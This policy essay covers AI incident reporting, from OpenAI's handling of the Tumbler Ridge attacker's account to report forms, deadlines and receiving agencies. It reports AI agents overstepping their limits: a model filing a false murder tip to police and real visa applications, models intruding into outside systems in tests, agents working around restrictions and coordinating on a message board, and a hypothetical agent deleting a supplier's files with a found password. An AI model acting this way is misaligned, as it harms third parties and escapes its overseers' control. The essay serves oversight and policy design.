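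About a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Wall Street Journal reported this, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

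Nobody can say whether a call in June would have prevented the attack. The law professor Robert Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the attacker well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to the home and had seized firearms there, which the lawful owner then petitioned to get back. A report from OpenAI might have changed their minds about the guns, or it might have added nothing to what they knew. The conversations would help to settle this, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler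 Ridge shooting* (2026).

O'Leary's letter also says that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months" earlier, which seems to place the change before the shooting. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. So for some time before the attack, OpenAI apparently had a record of the account and criteria that called for referring it, but nobody had applied the new criteria to the old case. Diab reports that it was March 2026 before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured the minister that the company would re-examine past cases. A company that loosens its criteria should immediately recheck its recent bans against them. This takes fairly little work, because staff have already separated those cases from ordinary conversations.

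Altman apologised for the failure to notify the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). In September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman under California law. The case centres on a duty to warn, which Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) reports no court has applied to an AI company. Even an untested claim affects what companies do. In the filing formula, it raises the expected penalty for not reporting, while a needless report still has almost no downside.

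### What companies promise and what the law requires

In August 2025, two months after it banned the attacker, OpenAI published a short description of its policy. Al-Sibai quotes it in an article about users' angry reaction. Many of them had not known that the company scanned their conversations for threats. The table compares this description with OpenAI's current policy and with a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy, as paraphrased in *Anthropic’s new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

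| Policy | When the company may report a user | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | It "may" refer the case |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing | It notifies the police |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property | It "may" share the data |

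OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" but no longer expects a user to spell out a plan. It previously only allowed itself to report users, and now comes close to promising that it will. Anthropic's clause covers more, since it includes property and does not require the harm to be imminent, but it only reserves the right to report. Neither users nor police can tell from it what Anthropic will report. Google's YouTube Kids policy uses similar good-faith language, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, but a policy for a children's video service is a poor guide to how Google treats chatbot users.

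Companies have separate rules for police requests. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic both ask for valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in emergencies involving death or physical injury. A voluntary referral gives police information without a warrant, which is one reason civil libertarians worry about it.

Canada's government responded to the shooting with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. For chatbots, the text that the Parliament of Canada published at first reading does not require companies to report anyone to the police. It requires each company to give a new Digital Safety Commission a plan that includes:

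- the criteria and processes, "if any", by which it decides whether to notify the police that a user may kill or seriously injure somebody
- the number of notifications it made, the agencies it notified and the circumstances

The public version of the plan must leave out the circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none. The plan also doesn't have to include a count of the cases that staff considered and decided not to refer, so the Tumbler Ridge account would not have appeared in it. This is a serious gap because a sample of those cases is the best available evidence about recall.

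The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation as soon as a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm anyone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The government could add further measures for these situations by regulation, which might allow it to make referral compulsory later. The parliamentary committee had nearly finished its hearings by early December and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

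Critics disagree about whether the government should go further. After the shooting, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canadians expected companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way" (Bloomberg, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that even the present bill goes too far, because vague duties and large penalties will push companies to send false alarms to the police. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, takes a middle position. She told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). According to 620 CKRM, a Canadian radio station, Laidlaw thinks a narrow legal baseline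 is possible but would probably differ little from the policy OpenAI says it already had. If that is right, such a law might not have produced a report in June 2025 either.

### One billion users

Reporting every suspicion does not work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. A filter flags 99 percent of the planners and only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 planners and about a million other people, so only about one in a thousand flagged users is planning violence. For even half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million.

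Even these numbers understate the false flags, because they assume that the filter makes only one decision about each user. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, a user who had one harmless conversation a day would have about a 31 percent chance of being flagged at least once within a year. In practice the errors would cluster on certain people, such as crime novelists, who would trigger the filter repeatedly.

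Human reviewers greatly reduce the number of harmless users reported. Suppose they forward 90 percent of the planners and only 1 percent of the harmless users. If each review takes ten minutes, the company needs about 100 full-time reviewers, which a business of that size can afford. Suppose the company then reports only users who meet a test of imminent and credible harm. Many planners never mention a date or a target, so suppose only 40 percent of the remaining planners meet the test, along with 2 percent of the remaining harmless users.

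| Whom the company reports | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the filter flags | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Everyone the reviewers pass on | 891 | 10,000 | 8% | 89% |
| Only those who also pass the imminence test | 356 | 200 | 64% | 36% |

With the imminence test, about two in three reports are correct, but the company does not report 644 planners. The filter misses 10 of them and the reviewers miss 99. The test excludes the other 535, even though experienced staff have already read their conversations and found them worrying.

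OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate it would make a little over 800 a year from hundreds of millions of users. That is much closer to the 556 reports in the bottom row of the table than to the nearly 11,000 in the middle one, so OpenAI is probably still applying a strict test. The company has not disclosed how many of the referrals led to an arrest, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a report on its safeguards every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including these figures.

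The imminence test has a weakness when the company also bans the user. The Tumbler Ridge attack came more than seven months after OpenAI closed the attacker's account. If the attacker had no definite plan in June, a reviewer who found no imminent danger applied the company's standard correctly. The test makes more sense for a therapist, who will see the patient again and can call the police if things get worse. A company that has banned someone may never get another chance to assess them. It would do better to use the seriousness and credibility of the threat to decide whether to report, and imminence to decide how quickly and to whom.

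Even careful reviewers lack information about the user. Professionals who assess threats consider a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, but Diab argues that AI companies have "fragments of language" and almost none of this context. A reviewer can often tell a short story from a list of bomb materials, but the text of a role-played shooting may look the same whether it is a game, a fantasy or a rehearsal.

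### The CyberTipline

American technology companies already report users on a very large scale for suspected child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires them to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking when they become aware of them. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run since 1998.

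The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The public sent only about 170,000 of them, and just over 300 companies sent the rest. Five companies accounted for more than three-quarters of all reports. NCMEC passed more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement as "referrals", meaning the company had supplied enough information to act on. It classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", because they lacked that information or concerned images already reported many times. The two figures add up to more than the total, so they do not give an exact share of actionable reports. NCMEC also identified about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

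Child sexual abuse images are much easier to detect than violence. Software can recognise a known image by its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and possessing the image is itself a crime, so nobody has to predict what a user will do. Yet more than 10 percent of the companies' reports lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened, so NCMEC could not choose a police force to send them to. At 12 companies that had each made at least 100 reports, more than half of the reports had this fault. The 12 include Amazon's AI services, the chatbot company Character Technologies and xAI, which makes Grok.

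Duplicates add to the workload, since only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. NCMEC labels each file once and software then recognises any copies, so its analysts can concentrate on new material that may show a child who is still being abused. This method doesn't work for violent conversations, because each one is different.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at technology companies, NCMEC and the police for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford study that examined the bottlenecks. They found that officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports and also couldn't tell from them which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single image, yet one would lead nowhere and the other would lead to somebody who was abusing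 a child. Automated reporting could also slow the police down. If no employee had looked at a file before the company reported it, the police could need a warrant to open it, because of the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Skipping a few seconds of human review can therefore delay an investigator by days.

Automated reports from AI companies can quickly distort the statistics, and they have already done so. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting possible abuse images in data for training AI models, and none of these reports contained anything the police could act on. AI-related reports rose more than twentyfold between 2024 and 2025, but only about sixfold if Amazon's are excluded. A later version of NCMEC's page gives the 2025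 figure as "more than 400,000", which evidently leaves out Amazon's reports.

The remaining reports are more useful, but unevenly so. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks most of them down:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse images with AI tools, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | More than 133,000 |
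| Users uploading images and typing prompts to try to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse images in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | About 3,000 |

The CyberTipline also provides good evidence that a legal duty can make companies report cases they had not been reporting. Until 2024, companies did not have to report child sex trafficking. Their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after Congress made reporting compulsory. NCMEC considers the higher figure more realistic. Some of the new reports will be mistaken, but it is hard to believe that companies were reporting all the serious cases before.

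However, the law requires companies to report only what they become aware of, not to look for it. NCMEC shares its list of hashes with 78 companies, which use it voluntarily. A similar duty for threats of violence would give AI companies a reason to scan less, because they wouldn't have to report conversations they never flagged. A legislature could require them to scan, but private firms would then have to read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people on the state's behalf. In the United States, this could also make the resulting evidence inadmissible.

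### What mistaken reports cost

OpenAI has said that its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports as support. In one, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, that a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for something he never meant to do, and it would be difficult to tell which from only half the conversation.

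In the invented example, a company that drops its imminence test reports 535 more planners and 9,800 more harmless users, or about 18 harmless users for each additional planner. The number of harmless users reported for each attack prevented is higher, because some planners would never have attacked and the police cannot stop all of those who would. If one planner in ten would attack and the police stop half of those, the company reports about 370 more harmless users for each additional attack prevented.

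Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what happens to those people. If an officer or a mental-health worker visits and talks to them, stopping a school shooting seems to justify 370 uncomfortable conversations. If armed police break down their doors, or a court keeps them in jail for weeks, the harm is far too great. The debate in Canada has concentrated on when companies should report, but governments control the response and could make mistaken reports much less harmful by training the police to treat these reports as weak evidence.

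Reporting a user reduces their privacy even if the police take no action. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and Osman (2026) quotes Canadian advocates who warn that efforts to prevent future tragedies could expose these conversations. A referral puts them in a police file, where they may remain long after the police have decided that the person is harmless. A bank customer who is reported also loses some privacy, but a list of cash deposits reveals much less than a year of chatbot conversations.

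Diab also fears that people who expect a police report will stop using chatbots to work through difficult emotions. This is plausible, but Diab gives no data on it. OpenAI estimates that more than 500,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so if fear of the police deterred only 1 percent of them, that would be more than 5,000 people a week. It's less clear whether they would be worse off, since some chatbots have encouraged delusions. OpenAI treats suicidal users separately, which should limit the damage if users know about it. A clear public standard would help more than a vague one, because someone who wants to talk about an angry fantasy could see that the company doesn't report fantasies.

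People planning an attack can also read the standard. Some will stop confiding in chatbots, just as money launderers keep their deposits below $10,000 to avoid being reported. That would mean fewer warnings, but those people would also lose a chatbot's help.

As a compromise, companies could send their reports to an independent body of trained threat assessors, which would decide what to pass to the police. Canadian banks already report to an agency of this kind. Diab accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting but objects that it would still be working from fragments of conversation. However, if the assessors could check names against police and firearms records, they could supply the context that Diab says companies lack. Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the conversations, while the police knew about the hospital stays and the guns. With both, assessors could alert an officer the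 same day if the police had recently seized the guns of the person making a threat, and let the same threat wait if the person had no history.

The loss of privacy would be considerable, because the body would hold the private conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. A time limit on keeping them would reduce it. Under Bill C-34, social media companies that take down violent extremist posts must keep them for a year and then destroy them. The same rule could apply to reports about chatbot users whom the assessors decide not to refer. A year would have covered the months between the ban and the attack in Tumbler Ridge.

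## What a report must contain and when

To be useful, a report needs to tell the official who receives it what happened, why the company thinks it matters, how sure the company is, what evidence it has kept and what it wants the official to do.

A recent case shows how these needs differ between readers. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On a site where the public can send Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders, it filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records and confirmed that it had been labeled as spam and had never reached them.

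The police needed only the website, the date and the case to find the tip. An engineer at another AI company doesn't need those details but would want to know why a model that was inventing practice tasks could submit forms on live websites. The EU's Code of Practice directly addresses an official's needs by having developers state what, if anything, they recommend that the authorities do.

A company's confidence in each report matters most when there are many reports. In the earlier example of 100,000 flagged events, the company's staff could sort the events into three groups, but under the highest penalty the agency received them all mixed together and found an average of 0.4 serious events. If every report carried the letter of its group, the agency could read all 200 reports from group A and another 200 from group B, and would find about 61. This would take only one box on the form, but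 the company would have to fill it in honestly. A cautious company may tick "high" every time, and Italian banks rated about two-thirds of their own reports as high-risk. Having a company rank its reports against each other would prevent this, since they cannot all be at the top.

### Fixed fields and free text

The routine bank report on large cash transactions has fixed fields, while a suspicious activity report (SAR) also has room for a written description of what happened. Suppose a customer deposits $12,000 in cash and asks the teller whether two smaller deposits would have avoided the paperwork. The cash report will show the amount, the account and the customer's name, but only a SAR has room for the question, which is what makes the deposit suspicious.

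An agency cannot easily count written accounts, so the SAR also has categories. Frase and Dixon, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, note that FinCEN updates the categories as new trends emerge, so a kind of crime that first appears in the written accounts can later get its own box. AI reports will need both categories and free text for the same reason, since few people before the Hugging Face hack would have thought to include a box for agents that coordinate on an unsanctioned message board.

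SB 53 sets a very low minimum for California's form, which must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services could add others. The other forms in the table are longer. Sidhu and colleagues compare three of them before proposing their own, and find that the three differ most in how they handle causes.

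| Form | Information about the system | Information about the cause | Information about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whether the incident involved internal use | No separate field | No separate field |
| European Commission template | Database ID, serial or batch number, software version | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause to follow | Type and severity, mainly for users |
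| CSET components | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Detailed categories from the start | Severity, frequency and whether the harm can be put right |
| OECD common framework | Usage, autonomy, interaction with other systems | Direct cause or contributing factor, such as misuse or human error | Type, severity and affected groups, such as children or businesses |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Name, version, use, setup and safeguards | Suspected factors, from a list and in free text | Type, number of people affected, economic damage |

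(Model cards, system cards and datasheets are documents in which developers describe a model, a product built on it, or its training data. The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries, and its framework has 29 criteria.)

In Sidhu and colleagues' template, companies mark dates, numbers of victims and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. This is the template's most useful idea, because an empty box for the number of victims could mean that there were none or that nobody has counted. A "known but withheld" option would also be sensible, given the British callers whose lawyers had not authorised them to say more about a data breach. The template also separates the description of what the system did from theories about why, so the facts remain usable if the first theory is wrong.

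Filling in the template for the Philadelphia tip shows where the template needs work. The list of intended uses includes facial recognition, medical diagnosis and recruitment, but not testing, so the company would have to choose "other". It would probably choose "other" again for the type of harm, because that list has no option for a false statement to the police or for no harm. The free-text fields on the model's autonomy and its connections to outside tools would work much better. The form for initial and follow-up reports has no field for the evidence the company has kept or for what the company wants the recipient to do.

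Longer forms are not always better, because each field takes time to complete and a company may fill the ones it dislikes with vague phrases. It helps to ask what each field is for:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Sorting | Whether the event is continuing, whether anyone is in danger, whether the victims know, the type of event, how sure the company is |
| Learning | The agent's instructions and permissions, what it did and in what order, which controls failed and which worked, how the company found out |
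| Mostly burden | Model architecture, release date and general documentation, if the agency already has them |

The fields in the last row would be useful to a European regulator that receives reports about hundreds of products. A state that deals with a handful of frontier developers could instead keep one file for each model and have each report refer to it. The number of people harmed is valuable for both sorting and learning, but a company often cannot know it on the first day, so an early report should allow an estimate or "unknown".

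### Occurrence, detection and notification

An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police 9 days later, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the episode involves at least three different clocks.

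Anthropic disclosed another case at about the same time. A model was meant to practise on a copy of a US government form, but the copy did not load, so the model went to the State Department's website and submitted the real one. Hoefer writes that it sent 20 incomplete visa applications and that the department processed none of them. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, dates one application to May and 19 to August, and reports that Anthropic told the department on October 8, but does not say when Anthropic noticed.

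The table also includes Anthropic's earlier disclosures about models that got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The date of the earliest disclosure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the other dates come from Anthropic.

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic noticed | Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
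| False murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Not stated | October 8 |
| Three intrusions during hacking tests | Earliest in April | July 24 | July 27 |
| A fourth intrusion | January | August | By September 9 |

Anthropic sent notices about the three intrusions within three days of identifying them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything.

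Reporting deadlines nearly always start when the company discovers an event, so they affect only the time between discovery and report, which is the shorter part of these delays. A one-day deadline would have cut the 81-day delay in telling the Philadelphia police about the tip by 8 days. If Anthropic had instead had to review the logs of every agent with internet access within a week, and had caught the tip that way, the police would have known within 16 days, even if Anthropic had taken just as long to notify them after discovering it.

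SB 53's form requires only the date of the incident, so the state would not see how long the company took to notice it or tell the people affected. A better form would have separate fields for when the event happened, when the company noticed, when it told the people affected, and how it found out. It would also need to define "noticed". Before the Hugging Face hack, a security tool raised an alarm and OpenAI staff let the evaluation continue, so the company could date its discovery to the alarm or to the day somebody understood what the alarm meant. Both dates are useful, because a long gap between them points to a problem with how staff handle alarms rather than with the software that raises them.

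The end date is ambiguous too. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's form does not define it, and their own template uses the date the system returned to normal. Anthropic shut down the testing process behind the false tip, but the tip was still in the police website's records when officers looked for it. For an emergency response, it matters both whether the model has stopped and whether anyone has dealt with its remaining effects.

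A public account of an incident cannot replace a report to the authorities. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved and some of the detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but an agency would need the names to check on the victims. The public version is still useful to engineers. It groups the incidents into four types, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop, and other companies could test their own models for this.

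### Deadlines and stages

A company usually learns that something has gone wrong long before it learns why. If it must explain the incident fully at once, it will guess or stall, but if it can wait until it has an explanation, the warning will come too late to help. The usual solution is to report in stages. Frase and Dixon suggest a fast report with basic details for severe incidents such as deaths, followed later by a root cause analysis. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the agency number the first report and that the company use the same number on its updates and final report, so that nobody mistakes them for new incidents.

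The present rules differ in their deadlines and even more in what they require afterwards.

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company may amend its report |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
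| Code of Practice (EU) | The same, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours to report an incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would allow only 24 hours from discovery, so that a government agency could coordinate an emergency response. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents "immediately", but its statement specified no penalties, according to Aydogan.

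A 24-hour deadline is reasonable only if the first notice is very short. It should cover what happened, whether it is still happening, who may be in danger, whether those people know, and whom to call at the company. Staff can answer most of these questions within hours and mark the rest as unknown. British companies often lacked the facts when their data-breach reports were due, but a form that allows for unknowns makes such gaps acceptable.

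California's 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police, and not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services. That suits an emergency, since the office may have nobody to send. Letting companies choose whether to amend their reports is weaker, because a company could send a vague report on day 15, learn the cause on day 40 and never report it.

A first report should list which records the company has searched and which it has not, and the law should require a correction when that changes. In July, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions after using an AI agent to search its transcripts. Anthropic later explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It found them in August while preparing material for the evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth intrusion, from January. It then widened the search to roughly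 481 million transcripts. The July account was honest, but a state that had treated it as final would have recorded three incidents instead of four.

### Evidence, and which agent acted

The quality of later reports depends on records, some of which can disappear within hours. The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes collecting and retaining evidence among its ten voluntary practices. It also advises developers to use single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning that an agent works on machines that exist for only one task. This makes it harder for the agent to leave anything behind, but any log stored only on such a machine is lost with it. Developers therefore have to send the logs elsewhere while the agent is still working, preferably to a place where the agent cannot edit them.

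Sidhu and colleagues want logs to record the inputs and outputs, the model's version and settings, and every change to its safeguards or to the tools it can use. They also want the logs to reveal tampering. One way is to give each entry a hash calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so that altering an old entry changes every later hash. If a company includes the latest hash in its first notice, it can keep the log confidential for the time being, and an investigator can later check whether the entries up to that point have been changed.

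Repairs can also destroy evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before they alter a system in a way that may affect a later search for causes. A company with a dangerous agent still running shouldn't wait for a government office to open before it acts. It can usually disconnect the agent, then copy its state and logs before changing anything else.

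When an incident involves many agents, as the Hugging Face hack did, and they are copies of the same model, the model's name and version do not show which agent did what. Each agent needs its own identifier, attached to every action it takes, and a record of its instructions and of any agent that started it. It also needs its own passwords, because if 50 agents log in with the same one, they will appear in the victim's records as a single user.

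Investigators also need to know what each agent read. If agent A posts a plan on a message board and agent B carries it out, agent B's actions will look spontaneous to anyone who has only a list of the commands it ran. A record of what an agent read can also show whether an outside attacker directed it, in which case the event is not a control incident under the federal definition.

Companies may not already keep all this. Sidhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough for tracing incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection among its areas for future work. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) Keeping full logs of customers' conversations would also seriously intrude on their privacy. A law could start by requiring complete records of internal tests,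 since most of these involve no customers.

### The lesson from drug trials

A prompt report with good evidence can still be useless if nobody has asked whether the suspected cause was the real one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has struggled with this in clinical trials. Companies testing a new drug must report serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days, or 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening. But patients in a cancer trial are often very ill, and some will have heart attacks whether or not they take the drug, so a report of one heart attack is almost no evidence that the drug caused it.

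Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 similar patients do not. Thirty of the patients who took the drug have heart attacks, compared with 12 of those who did not. If the FDA received the 30 reports one at a time, each would describe a sick person who had a heart attack. But comparing the totals for the two groups shows a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in 100 trials.

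Under a 2010 FDA rule, companies make these judgements before they report, and they should send an expedited report only if there is evidence that the drug caused the event. One case can be enough if the condition is rare and drugs are known to cause it, as with some severe liver injuries. If the event is common among such patients even without the drug, the company has to analyse all the cases together and report if the event occurs more often with the drug.

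The rule did not solve the problem. Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, found that the FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 such reports a year from 2006 to 2014. They audited 160 reports from 2015, five years after the rule, and judged only 22 of them, or 14 percent, to be informative. The sample was small and came from one office, but even allowing for sampling error, the share of informative reports there was probably no more than about 20 percent. In draft guidance from December 2015, the FDA recommended that companies set up committees to review all the accumulating safety data on a drug.

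A likely reason for the disappointing result is that, although the rule changed what drug companies were supposed to send, they still risked more, as banks do, by leaving out a case than by sending a useless report. Analysing cases together can also require somebody to see which patients received the drug, which trials normally keep secret to avoid bias.

AI laws have barely begun to deal with combined analysis. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules in places that have no frontier developer of their own. They found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, as Gomez and colleagues had found in California and the EU.

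Analysing reports together makes most sense for harms that also happen without AI. Some chatbot users would have become psychotic anyway, so a single case is weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause, and comparing rates of psychosis would be far more informative. When an agent breaks into a server, investigators can usually tell from the logs what did it. In such cases, requiring a judgement about causes before the first report would add little and would give a company that fears exposure a respectable reason to delay.

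### One incident, two reports

Suppose a law requires developers to report control incidents within three days. A developer has asked an agent to repair some failing software tests. The agent finds a password in an old log file, uses it to enter a supplier's storage account and deletes 212 of the supplier's files to make room for its own. The developer's lawyers might send this:

> On or around March 3, during internal research, an automated process associated with a pre-release model may have interacted with a third-party resource in an unexpected way. We are submitting this report as a precaution and do not concede that the event meets the statutory definition. We have no evidence of material harm so far, and our investigation is ongoing. We take security seriously and have implemented additional measures.

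This gives a date, some reason for reporting, a short statement and the fact that the use was internal, so it would arguably fill all four fields that SB 53 requires. But the agency cannot tell who the third party is, whether that party knows what happened, or whether the agent is still running. "No evidence of material harm" would be true even if nobody at the company had looked for harm.

The engineers could have written this instead, in about an hour:

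> At 23:40 on March 3, one of our agents deleted 212 files from a storage account belonging to Tarn Data, which supplies us with test data. We had asked the agent to repair failing software tests. It found Tarn's password in an old log file, and nobody had told it to use the account. We know this from the agent's log, and Tarn's records agree. A monitor raised an alert at 23:52, but the engineer on call closed it as a false alarm. A colleague reopened it at 10:15 on March 5, and by 10:30 we had stopped all 40 agents working on similar tasks. We phoned Tarn at 11:00. Tarn has restored 197 files from backups. We do not know whether the other 15 contained personal data. We think this matters because the agent went looking for passwords it did not need. We have checked 2,100 runs since February 1 and found the same search in 6 of them, but no other case of an agent using what it found. We have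 not checked about 9,000 older runs. The agent's identifier is 7731-04, and it ran on version 0.9 of the model. We have kept its instructions, its full command log and a copy of the machine. We know of no danger to anyone. Please warn other developers that our testing tool, whose name and version we attach, writes passwords into its logs. We will send an update by March 20 and an analysis of the causes by May 5.

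The sentence about the engineer who closed the alert is probably the one a lawyer would most want to cut. Without it, readers would assume the monitor had missed the deletion, and other companies might buy better monitors when they needed to change how their staff respond to alerts.

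## How agencies receive and sort reports

A clear report does little good if nobody reads it for a month. Most agencies that receive AI reports are new to the work, and from 2027 a company may have to report the same incident to four or five of them.

### The recipients

California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports through an online portal at the state's cybersecurity centre. According to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office's page on SB 53, developers use the portal to report critical safety incidents and submit summaries of risks from internal use. Members of the public can also file there in confidence. The page doesn't give the number of reports or staff. SB 53 requires the office to publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, so a first official count may come then. The office seems to be recruiting, since Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's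 co-authors on the Carnegie study of the law, now works there.

California may soon expect much more of whoever reads these reports. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting and the authority to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. An office with that authority must read reports promptly, even on weekends. It also needs staff who can tell a real loss of control from a badly worded log entry, because a mistake would either leave a dangerous model running or shut one down needlessly.

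New York's RAISE Act created an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026). Illinois will be the third state to collect reports. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office receives reports about the most capable general-purpose models. Reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities in the countries where the incidents happened.

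The US federal government is setting up two channels. The first is based on "Notify Government", one of the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Hoefer notes that companies can share near misses as well as incidents with all three agencies. The White House's AI task force is designing the second channel. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

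Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the task force's system, which should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so filing may remain voluntary. In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). Including these organisations would add thousands of possible filers to a system for a handful of AI companies.

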